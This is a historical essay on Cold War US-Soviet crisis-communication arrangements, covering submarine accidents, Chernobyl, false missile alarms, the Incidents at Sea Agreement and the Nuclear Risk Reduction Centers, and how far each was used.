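Another Soviet ship took K-219 in tow, but the line broke. K-219 sank at 11:03 a.m. Moscow time on Monday 6 October, about three hours after the navy's commanders heard that the tow had failed. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met the same day. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) is a translation of the secret record of that meeting.

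Gorbachev told his colleagues that the quick notice had been worthwhile, because Reagan had thanked them and the Americans had offered help. He then spent much of the meeting questioning the head of the navy, Vladimir Chernavin. He asked why the towline had broken and why fire had started after the submarine surfaced. He also asked, "This couldn't be sabotage?" Chernavin answered that he had no data to support that, and described a suspected short circuit in a pump.

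The record contains only one question and one answer about sabotage, after which Gorbachev asked whether the crew had been incompetent. This is weak support for *Bernews*'s claim that he was hiding Kremlin fears of American sabotage from Washington. Still, he had lost a missile submarine near the American coast, did not know why, and briefly wondered whether someone had done it deliberately. Article 5 gave him the right to ask Washington what it knew. The record shows nobody at the meeting suggesting this, although the Americans had information to offer. According to the White House's *News Summary* (1986), a digest of the press for 7 October, the Defense Department was already explaining that liquid fuel in a missile had caught fire and blown the cap off its tube.

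The Politburo agreed to tell the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), allied governments and the Soviet public that the submarine had sunk. As the members discussed the wording, they weakened the warning about contamination. Gorbachev first proposed to say that experts thought radioactive contamination was possible at great depth after some time. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted to add that the contamination would not be on a dangerous scale. Gorbachev then suggested saying only that experts were studying the consequences, and by the end of the meeting he wanted to say there was no threat of contamination. Chernavin had just told him that corrosion would slowly release radioactivity, though he expected it to stay far below the surface.

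They also discussed how to keep the Americans from raising the wreck. Gorbachev proposed announcing that the Soviet Union was preparing further technical measures. When asked about recovery, an American admiral, Powell Carter, said it was a Soviet responsibility. Kudrik (2003), writing for the environmental group Bellona, translates parts of the same record and doubts that it shows much new openness. In his view, officials tried to calm the public and keep Americans away from the wreck, and did the same when the submarine *Kursk* sank in 2000.

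#### Did the 1971 agreement apply?

None of these records or reports mentions the Accidents Measures Agreement, and none shows that the message travelled over the hotline. The accident as Gorbachev described it also fell outside Article 2, which applies when a nuclear weapon might detonate, because he wrote that none would. Article 5 fits better, since the fire was unexplained and Washington might have misread the Soviet ships gathering around the submarine, but it allows such a message without requiring one.

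The notice does fairly well on the tests used for the hotline. Gorbachev sent it, it came before any American decision that could have led to trouble, and the Americans believed it and could check it using their own aircraft. It is harder to find a decision that the notice changed. The *Monitor* credited it with removing possible friction before the two leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 October, but nobody has shown that the United States was about to do anything rash.

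### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, a little over five months before the fire on K-219. The 1971 agreement did not cover the accident because no nuclear weapon was involved. Moscow told neither its neighbours nor Washington. According to RNA News' *Chernobyl Declassified Files Translated 4*, which reprints an Archive translation, the full Politburo first discussed the accident on 28 April. That morning, workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive contamination that did not come from their plant. Moscow published a few sentences about the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats had started asking questions.

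The silence badly hurt the Soviet government abroad, as fallout contaminated crops and livestock across Europe. There were problems at home too, where Gorbachev complained in July that nothing had been ready and that the medical services did not have enough instruments to measure radiation doses, according to his aide's notes (Chernyaev, 1986, *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*).

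On 26 September 1986, one week before the fire on K-219, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to notify affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if an accident releases or may release radioactive material that crosses a border and could affect safety in another country. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and answer requests for more information as far as it reasonably can. The duty covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", so it includes reactors in submarines. Governments may choose whether to report accidents that the duty does not cover, such as those with nuclear weapons.

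Both texts rely on the government that had the accident to judge how serious it is. A false judgement is easier to catch under the convention, because neighbours can measure radiation with their own instruments, as the Swedes did, but cannot measure a risk of nuclear war. The convention was not yet in force when K-219 sank (it took effect on 27 October 1986), but Moscow informed the IAEA anyway.

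### *Komsomolets*, 1989

On 7 April 1989, a fire broke out aboard the Soviet submarine *Komsomolets* in the Norwegian Sea, about 300 miles off Norway. It surfaced, burned for more than five hours and sank at about 5:15 p.m. local time. Forty-two of the 69 people aboard died.

Gorbachev's message reached the Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, at about 5 a.m. on Saturday, about 18 hours after the fire began and more than an hour after the British government received a similar message (Randal, 1989, *Soviets Say 42 Killed Aboard Sub*). Gorbachev said in it that the reactors were safe. Norwegian officials were annoyed, and the foreign ministry's spokesman called the Soviet information "accurate but scant". Soviet officials at first refused to say whether the submarine carried nuclear weapons, but on Sunday Tass reported two nuclear warheads on board.

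The Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say* gives a mundane explanation for the timing. Gorbachev and his foreign minister were flying home from London when the news came. Gorbachev went to his office late Friday night, heard from naval officers and reactor specialists, and only then wrote to Brundtland, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and President George Bush. Moscow told the IAEA early Saturday. Sources in Moscow said the Kremlin had wanted to release the news as soon as the facts were clear.

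Relations between the two blocs were then better than they had been for decades, but the delay still mattered because men were in the water. A Norwegian news agency claimed that rescue helicopters could have arrived hours before the Soviet fishing vessels if Moscow had asked promptly, according to *Soviet sub carried two nuclear warheads*, a contemporary press report. The Soviets also declined an offer of helicopters from a Norwegian base 370 miles away, and a Norwegian defense spokesman would not say whether those helicopters could have saved more lives. If only the head of state can send a notice, it will be slow to go out when the head of state is on a plane.

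### False alarms that the other side read about in the newspapers

Article 3 was written with the fear of a false warning in mind, and the best tests of it came from American computers.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning display, which also fed the Pentagon and the bomber command. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed American diplomats at NATO, says every command identified the data as false in less than six minutes.

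Washington did not tell Moscow about the false alarm. The 1971 agreement could be read strictly as not requiring it to, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and the objects existed only on a screen. There was also little time, since the hotline staff needed up to five minutes to transmit even a short approved message, and by then the alarm was nearly over. But the fighters had taken off, and Soviet officers watching them had no way to know why. Washington could still have sent an explanation that afternoon.

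The Soviet leadership apparently learned of the alarm from the American press. On 13 November Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered a message from Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to President Carter. (The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the 14th, the date of a State Department cable about the message, but the telegram to NATO twice gives the 13th.) Brezhnev called the episode "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was especially worried by reports that American leaders had not known of the alarm at the time. He could have requested an explanation using the code ATOM 555, available since 1977, but instead he complained privately through his ambassador.

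American officials argued for three weeks about how to reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the complaint was reasonable. In a memo of 16 November, held by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Washington wouldn't also worry if the Soviet Union had a similar false alarm. He added that false alerts were not rare. He called the Pentagon's proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and drafted a plainer one that began by calling Brezhnev's concern understandable.

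Shulman lost the argument, and on 4 December a middle-ranking State Department official gave the Soviet embassy a statement that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. Later that month the Soviets replied that they had raised the matter out of a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

NATO was due to decide on 12 December whether to place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the State Department feared that Moscow would use the false alarm to turn allied governments against the plan. It therefore briefed the allies before it answered Brezhnev. The Pentagon had already given the gist of what happened to the Dutch defense ministry, which expected a question in parliament, on 14 November. Moscow did not receive a statement until 4 December, and it contained less information than the Dutch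 had been given. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, found an error even in the allied briefing, which attributed the launch of the fighters to an earlier alert.

There were more false alarms on 3 and 6 June 1980. A faulty 46-cent computer chip put wrong numbers into routine messages, and screens showed first 2 and then 200 missiles from Soviet submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. Once again the press published the story and the Soviets asked about it. Gromyko raised the alerts with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Edmund Muskie, the new secretary of state, about them. Muskie replied that false signals would not create a danger of war, because people would check them before anyone acted. This answer was at least civil and came within two weeks, but Muskie gave it only after the Soviets had asked.

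(A famous story belongs to one of these nights. In it, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, hears at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles are coming, and learns that the alarm is false a minute before he would have called the president. The Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, and the Arms Control Association in June 1980.)

The Soviet Union was no more forthcoming about its own systems. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite network indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. The case fits Article 3 better than the American alarms do, because the warning system itself had indicated missiles. Yet there is no known Soviet message to Washington about it, then or later in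 the Cold War, and the story became public only in the 1990s. Three and a half weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cuban missile crisis.

### Text, embarrassment or politics

| Event | Could the other side find out? | First known word between the governments |
|---|---|---|
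| False alarm, November 1979 | Yes, from the press within days | Soviet complaint after 4 days; American reply after 25 |
| False alarms, June 1980 | Yes, from the press | Soviet questions, by 16 June |
| False alarm, September 1983 | Hardly | None known |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Yes, fallout crossed borders | None before Moscow's public statement, after 2 days |
| K-219, October 1986 | Yes, she lay on the surface | Gorbachev's message, after about a day |
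| *Komsomolets*, April 1989 | Yes, Norwegian airmen saw the life rafts | Gorbachev's messages, after most of a day |

The wording of the 1971 agreement explains little about which incidents were reported. Gorbachev reported the fire on K-219 although Article 2 probably did not apply. Moscow did not report the alarm of 1983, which came close to what Article 3 described. The wording mattered mainly because it offered an excuse for silence, though nobody needed to use it. A government could always reply that it had judged there to be no risk of war, and Muskie's answer in 1980 came close to that. None of these cases was the kind the drafters feared most, an unexplained nuclear explosion or a weapon that might go off at any moment. The agreement may have worked well in such a case, or the case may never have arisen.

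Politics explains more, especially the tone. Shulman's draft described the same computer fault as the reply that went to Moscow, but officials chose the harsher reply while they were trying to hold NATO together. In 1986 both leaders wanted the Reykjavik meeting to succeed, and Reagan quickly sent thanks and offered help. But politics does not explain why the Americans said nothing on 9 November, since nobody seems to have considered telling Moscow.

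Fear of embarrassment explains most of the silences, if it includes the fear of being caught. Governments volunteered news only of accidents that others could see or would soon discover, and even then they put the reassurance first and left out embarrassing details, such as the warheads on *Komsomolets*. Even a visible accident could go unreported at first, as when Moscow said nothing for two days in 1986 while the cloud from Chernobyl drifted over Europe. By the time K-219 sank that October, the same leadership had learned how much damage that silence did, but it also had a summit a week away, and the records don't show which motive led it to report the sinking. *Komsomolets* helps a little to separate the two, because Gorbachev wrote to Washington, London and Oslo within a day in April 1989, when there was no summit to protect.

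## Why did the Incidents at Sea Agreement last?

On 25 May 1972, eight months after the Accidents Measures Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships and military aircraft should behave when they met. Both crews see a collision between their ships, so neither navy can hide it from the other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, and its yearly meetings went ahead after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the annexation of Crimea in 2014. It probably lasted because both navies' ships faced the same dangers, and because their officers could complain to each other regularly and in private.

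### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1950s most of the danger was in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars, and Soviet fighters shot down some of the planes. McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea* says more than a hundred airmen died. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites an account in which the Americans alone lost over 200 airmen.

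In the 1960s satellites took over much of this work, while the Soviet navy grew and began sailing far from home. According to McKinney, Soviet leaders changed their minds about sea power in July 1960, when an American submarine fired a ballistic missile from underwater. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute, drawing on an earlier book by Winkler, links the incidents to the naval build-up after the Cuban missile crisis.

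The first Soviet ships to harass American carriers were spy vessels that looked like trawlers. They manoeuvred aggressively to get a better look, and some collided with the ships they were watching. They were unarmed, so a collision was unlikely to turn into a battle. In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet warships began doing the same. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer *Walker*, which was trying to keep them away from the carrier *Hornet* while her aircraft were flying. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) dates this to May 1968, but McKinney gives the usual date of 1967 for the Sea of Japan clashes. On 25 May 1968, four years before the agreement was signed, a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed on another pass, killing everyone aboard the bomber.

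Both navies also rehearsed attacks on each other. A captain who sees a missile launcher turn towards his ship cannot tell whether its crew is practising, and he has very little time to decide. Redden and Saunders argue that this made incidents at sea more dangerous than the earlier ones in the air, where a few aircraft met in known places and ground controllers directed the pilots. At sea, other warships might be close enough to join in, and events could move faster than leaders in both capitals could respond.

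The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet government accepted in November 1970. Earlier in 1970 the Soviet navy had held Okean, an exercise with more than 200 ships in several parts of the world. A Soviet interpreter later told the Americans privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or skill for such encounters. Negotiators met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. By then President Richard Nixon had agreed to visit Moscow, and Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, was sure of a deal because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement during Nixon's visit.

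### What the navies agreed

The agreement's first rules cover how ships manoeuvre. Captains must strictly observe the international rules for preventing collisions. Ships operating near each other must stay "well clear" and keep out of the way of the other side's formations. Formations may not manoeuvre in busy waters where ships follow marked traffic lanes. Everyone must avoid hindering a ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies, since it cannot easily turn away.

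The agreement let ships go on spying, provided they kept far enough away to avoid a collision and did not embarrass or endanger the ship they were watching. Both governments had reason to want the spying to continue, because shadowing had already helped them both in June 1967, when Soviet ships knew where the American carriers were.

The agreement forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They may not launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge, which could blind the officers steering it. Pilots must approach ships and aircraft with caution, and may not practise attacks on them, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects nearby.

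Ships must signal what they intend to do, using the International Code of Signals or signals agreed between the two navies. They must also show a warning when exercising with submerged submarines. During the first year, the navies worked out additional signals so that captains with no common language could explain themselves.

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) describes a duty to warn mariners of dangers known in advance, such as a missile test over the sea, three to five days ahead through established radio broadcasts. The Federation of American Scientists adds that this period applies "as a rule". The warning goes to everybody at sea and needs no special line between governments.

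After a collision or other incident, the two sides must exchange "appropriate information". The U.S. Navy gives its account to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy gives its account to the American attaché in Moscow. This trigger is much easier to apply than the one in the Accidents Measures Agreement, because even a minor collision qualifies and nobody first has to judge whether there is a risk of nuclear war. Since the information only has to be "appropriate", each navy can still decide how much to tell.

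The two sides also had to meet within a year of signing, and at least yearly after that. A separate committee was to meet within six months to consider further measures. Its first meeting led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, that extended the ban on simulated attacks to the other country's non-military ships. The Soviet Union had a large and growing merchant fleet that its navy could not protect around the world, and Winkler thinks this was one reason it wanted agreed rules.

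### What they left out

The committee also had to consider whether fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft were workable, but the agreement never included any. A number would have made violations easier to prove, but a safe distance depends on speed, weather and the size of the ships. An aggressive captain might also have treated the minimum as permission to come that close every time. The rule to stay "well clear" required captains to use their judgement, and the two navies could argue about those judgements afterwards.

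The agreement has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines either. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on leaving such rules out. Submarines depend on staying hidden, and a duty to signal or keep a set distance would have given them away. Even a complaint about a collision would have revealed where a secret patrol had been.

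The third omission caused the most trouble. The agreement applied on the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about what a foreign warship could do closer to shore.

### Did the incidents stop?

Pedrozo writes that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He took the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not say what counted as an incident. The count depends heavily on the definition. Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* covers seven decades and, according to Bogart's review, lists some 250 hostile encounters. At 100 a year, the navies would have reached that total in two and a half years.

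The fall may also have had other causes. Redden and Saunders note that incidents at sea had already dropped from late 1968 through 1969 without an agreement, partly because of American complaints. They rose again in 1970, the year of Okean. A comparison of the years just before and just after 1972 might only reflect another such fluctuation.

Any count of incidents also depends on crews reporting them. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its personnel that they were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened its position at the yearly talks. Crews who are used to being followed may stop reporting it, and the count would then fall even though nothing at sea had changed.

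Better evidence is that specific practices stopped. John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, was expanding the American fleet to confront the Soviet one and had little reason to flatter the Soviets. In 1983 he told reporters that the agreement had "worked very well". When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting and it stopped. The Soviets in turn complained about how American fighters joined up with their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. In 1985 he said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. By Lehman's account, the talks met the hardest of the tests applied to the hotline, because both sides acted differently afterwards.

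The agreement faced a more dangerous test in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between the two navies and gives the agreement part of the credit. This is somewhat more convincing because he was arguing against a similar agreement with China. But the United States also raised the readiness of its forces that month, and captains on both sides could see that a collision might start a war, so they had good reason to be careful even without the agreement.

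### Yearly meetings in bad years

In the spring of 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the landing ship USS *Harlan County* went to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The Americans claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and protested to the Soviet naval attaché. Two more incidents followed before the end of the month (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

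The next yearly meeting was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the U.S. Navy, considered postponing it. Civilian officials at the Pentagon had already considered a delay, or a move to Vienna, because of Afghanistan. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against a delay, warning that the Soviets might treat it as a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. He also pointed out that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations, so the *Harlan County* incident was a reason to attend.

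The American delegation attended the talks but turned down the lavish outings that usually came with them. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Americans took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. Even so, Winkler describes the talks from 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

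In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American army officer. In response, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's review meeting from May to November. In a December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler treats this as the one notable interruption in a series of meetings that continued even when the two countries had suspended all other military contacts.

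The officers kept their talks out of the news. The American naval staff had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers it planned to discuss with the Soviets. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promising to punish the pilot. Schoette called this unheard of in arms control. Brezhnev had received no such admission or promise when he complained about the false alarm of November 1979.

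### The Black Sea, 1988

Under international law, a ship may cross another country's territorial waters without permission if its passage is "innocent", meaning it does nothing to threaten that country. The Soviet Union limited this right for foreign warships, and the United States did not accept those limits. In 1979 the Carter administration began a programme of sending ships and aircraft to challenge coastal claims it considered excessive.

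In March 1986 the cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* sailed close to the Crimean coast. Soviet warships warned them as they approached Sevastopol, and the Soviet foreign ministry protested, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). On 12 February 1988 both ships returned. The Soviet frigate *Bezzavetny* pushed into the side of the *Yorktown* to force it out to sea, and a smaller frigate did the same to the *Caron*. The *Yorktown* reported minor damage.

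The 1972 agreement could not have prevented the 1988 collisions in the Black Sea. It did not apply in territorial waters, and better signals would not have helped because neither side had misread the other. The American ships were there to assert a right of passage, and the Soviet ships rammed them to deny it.

The yearly review was useful anyway. When the navies met that summer, a Soviet admiral complained that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American side, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. When the two governments met in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, they issued a joint statement that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without asking permission. McKinney sees an unspoken bargain behind the statement, in which the Soviets conceded the right and the Americans stopped exercising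 it so conspicuously.

A separate agreement of June 1989, on dangerous military activities, did apply within national territory. It covers forces that enter by accident or because they have no choice, so it would not have applied to the *Yorktown* either. Under the same agreement, a side that detects interference with its military command networks may tell the other, which must then stop the interference if its own activities are causing it.

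### The agreement with Russia

Russia inherited the agreement, and the meetings continued. The two navies met in Moscow on 8 June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. The U.S. Navy had by then stopped regular contact with the Russian navy because of Crimea, as Copp (2016) reported in *Stars and Stripes*, but Admiral John Richardson, the head of the U.S. Navy, wanted more such talks. The navies met again in Moscow on 25 July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018), and on 25 May 2021, the agreement's 49th anniversary, according to McCurdy's *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (2021).

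Conduct at sea was worse than this record of meetings suggests. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* lists a series of Russian violations. In one, in April 2016, Russian fighters harassed the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. On 17 June 2016, nine days after the talks in Moscow, a Russian frigate interfered with an American carrier group that was flying aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean.

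The agreement survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Winkler wrote in December 2023 that it was still in place. The U.S. Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities* (2021) gives American ships current instructions for using the agreement and reissued the table of special signals. It is less clear whether the two navies have kept up the yearly meetings since the invasion.

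### Rival explanations

Winkler mostly credits how the navies handled complaints. Complaints went through naval attachés instead of diplomats, and each side knew it would have to face the other within a year. Sean Lynn-Jones made a related argument in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (*International Security*, spring 1985). He stressed that professional officers handled violations out of public view, though he also thought the two navies shared an interest in avoiding collisions. His study predates the delayed 1985 review and the Black Sea bumping.

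Redden and Saunders put more weight on what each navy could lose. Early in the Cold War, the Americans could spy on the Soviet Union from bases in Europe and Asia, and the Soviets had no equivalent. By the late 1960s, Soviet spy ships and long-range aircraft were working off both American coasts, where the Americans could harass them just as easily. Each side could then protect its own crews by leaving the other's alone. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation probably mattered even more, but concede that the evidence is too thin to rank the causes precisely. They also credit détente, the thaw in relations of the early 1970s. Détente helps explain why the two countries signed the agreement, but the agreement outlasted it; détente was over by 1980.

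Pride may also have helped. Pedrozo points out that the agreement gave the Soviet navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Soviet army did not have. Soviet admirals therefore had their own reason to keep the meetings going, whatever was happening at sea.

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | Whether incidents fell as Soviet ships and aircraft became vulnerable, and persisted where only one side was exposed | They fell briefly in 1968–69 without an agreement; the worst clash of the 1980s was off the Soviet coast |
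| Quiet, professional talks | Monthly counts for 1985, when the review came six months late | No such counts are public |
| Complaints through attachés and yearly reviews | Soviet orders to captains and pilots after American complaints | Lehman and Schoette describe changes and a promised punishment; the Soviet side is missing |
| Prestige for the Soviet navy | Soviet naval budgets and internal arguments for keeping the talks | Mostly inference by American writers |

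Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans. Even the interpreter's remark about inexperienced captains comes from the American record. McKinney's main criticism of Winkler is that he used hardly any Russian sources, although he interviewed or wrote to almost everyone important on the American side. It is therefore unclear whether Soviet officers accepted that they were usually at fault or thought the Americans were.

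Talks alone probably did not keep the peace, since the navies were still meeting in 2016 when Russian crews went back to dangerous behaviour. Equal exposure better explains why captains obeyed the rules for so long, but it does not explain why the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when some American officials wanted to cancel one. They continued because the agreement set a fixed yearly date. If the Americans had stayed away, they would have broken with that schedule and lost their chance to complain.

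## What have the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers done since 1988?

Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow on 1 April 1988, are in touch many times a day, whereas the two navies met once a year. Most of the centers' messages have been routine notices under arms control treaties. The one clear public case of a government using the centers to explain itself in an emergency came on 11 September 2001, and it is hard to tell how much that message mattered. The link has kept working through the war in Ukraine, and apparently since the expiry of the treaty that accounted for most of its US-Russian traffic.

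### What the senators wanted

The idea came from a working group that US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner set up in the early 1980s. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary. In a 1983 interim report, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, the group proposed centers that would "maintain a 24 hour watch" for events that might lead to nuclear incidents. Staff would exchange information about actions the other side could misread, and keep in close contact if terrorists were involved in a nuclear incident. They would also voluntarily discuss each side's nuclear doctrines, forces and activities. Such centers would have worked during crises as well as before them.

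That autumn, the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, and Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false alarm of a missile attack. In November, NATO held a nuclear exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet officers misread NATO's communications as signs that the United States was ready to launch a real strike, and the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its forces. American leaders did not know how much the Kremlin feared a first strike, so they had no obvious reason to send a reassuring message. The Soviets could have asked what the exercise meant, but if they expected an attack, they might not have trusted the answer.

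Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the crises of 1983 helped lead Nunn and Warner to sponsor a 1984 Senate resolution urging President Reagan to negotiate the centers with Moscow. If so, the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner was probably the main influence, because Petrov's false alarm was still secret and American intelligence agencies did not thoroughly investigate the Soviet war scare until 1990.

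Reagan and Gorbachev took up the idea at their Geneva summit in November 1985, and experts met twice in 1986. At Reykjavik that October, days after K-219 sank, the two leaders agreed to begin formal negotiations, which took one day in January 1987 and two in May. According to the official history reproduced in FAS's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the centers would exchange the notices that treaties required, a much smaller job than the senators had proposed, and the governments did not intend them to manage crises.

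### Who narrowed the plan?

Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of cutting the plan down to reduce Congress's influence over negotiations with Moscow. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite Barry Blechman among them. He had belonged to the working group, and in 1988 he published an article on the agreement titled "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk".

CIA reports on the talks put more of the responsibility on the Soviets. According to those reports, the American delegation suggested various roles for the centers, including sending notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. The CIA worked for the administration that Blechman and others suspected, but it wrote the reports in 1986 and 1987, before the critics published, so the reports were not a rebuttal.

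Both accounts could be true, because they concern different cuts to the senators' plan. Soviet resistance explains why the centers began with only nuclear matters, but not why they had no part in handling a crisis, which was the more ambitious half of the plan.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that little of importance was lost. They point out that Blechman himself, writing with Michael Krepon in 1986, had expected most of the centers' work to be technical and to happen before a crisis. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report also judged that the centers might be better at avoiding crises than at managing them. Their defence of the agreement is fair, but what was lost included the talks on doctrine and activities, which might have made an exercise like Able Archer easier to interpret. The two governments later agreed to notify each other of major strategic exercises, and the centers transmit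 those notices too.

### How a notice travels

The agreement's second protocol, in Friedersdorf's copy, describes the equipment. The centers had fax machines of the same make and model, connected by two satellite circuits. A device scrambled each message by combining it with random data from floppy disks, which each government supplied through its embassy, much as it had supplied tapes for the hotline. Operators could also type to each other on a separate coded channel to coordinate a transmission, and a printer recorded what they wrote. The United States provided the shared equipment, and the Soviet Union paid for its part. In the mid-1990s the two sides replaced fax with scanned files.

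Reagan put the American center in the State Department. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), its first director was H. Allen Holmes, an assistant secretary of state who kept his existing job. The State Department appointed a staff director to run the center day to day, and the Defense Department appointed the deputy. The Soviet Union put its center in the defense ministry, where the Russian one remains. Notices from Washington therefore go straight to the Russian military, while American diplomats have to pass Moscow's notices on to the Pentagon.

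The launch notification agreement of 31 May 1988 gave the centers one of their first regular tasks. It covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Earlier agreements had left gaps, as the U.S. Department of State explains in its introduction to the text. The 1971 agreement did not cover tests within a country's own territory, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement allowed a navy to warn ships away from an area without saying that the danger was a missile.

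The sender must give at least 24 hours' notice of a missile launch, stating the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. A notice is valid for four days from the planned date, so a short delay or a cancellation requires no second message. For a submarine launch, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area. The sender also chooses the size of the impact area. This lets the other side's warning crews recognise the missile without revealing the submarine's exact position.

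The two governments have agreed in advance what the notices contain, so staff can send one without asking a leader for permission. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as essentially preauthorised. Gorbachev's messages about the *Komsomolets*, by contrast, had to wait until he was back in Moscow. Each side writes in its own language, and the American staff translate incoming messages immediately and send them to the agencies concerned.

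An *ad hoc message*, one that no treaty requires, has only some of these benefits. The line is open and someone is on duty at the other end, but an official still has to decide whether to send the message and what to say.

### What the messages were about

The two centers exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988, under two agreements. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American center's traffic had reached 15,000 notices under 20 agreements by 1997. The figures are not strictly comparable, because by 1997 the American center was linked directly or indirectly with more than 100 countries. It had separate links to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, and it handled notices about chemical weapons and about armies in Europe. Russia also used its center for other purposes, including sending notices to China about forces near their shared border.

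The 2010 New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, produced over 25,000 notices. The table adds up yearly counts of the notices the American center sent and received. The center's director, Jody Daniel, gave these counts to Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

| Agreement | Subject | Messages, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 12,892 |
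| Vienna Document | Military forces and activities in Europe | 9,342 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | Tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons | 6,154 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 3,230 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | 864 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Ballistic missile and space launches | 581 |
| Two treaties on nuclear explosions | Underground tests and peaceful explosions | 96 |
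| Service and miscellaneous | Maintenance and other messages | 76 |
| Cyber measures | Incidents involving computer networks | 26 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Medium-range missiles | 20 |

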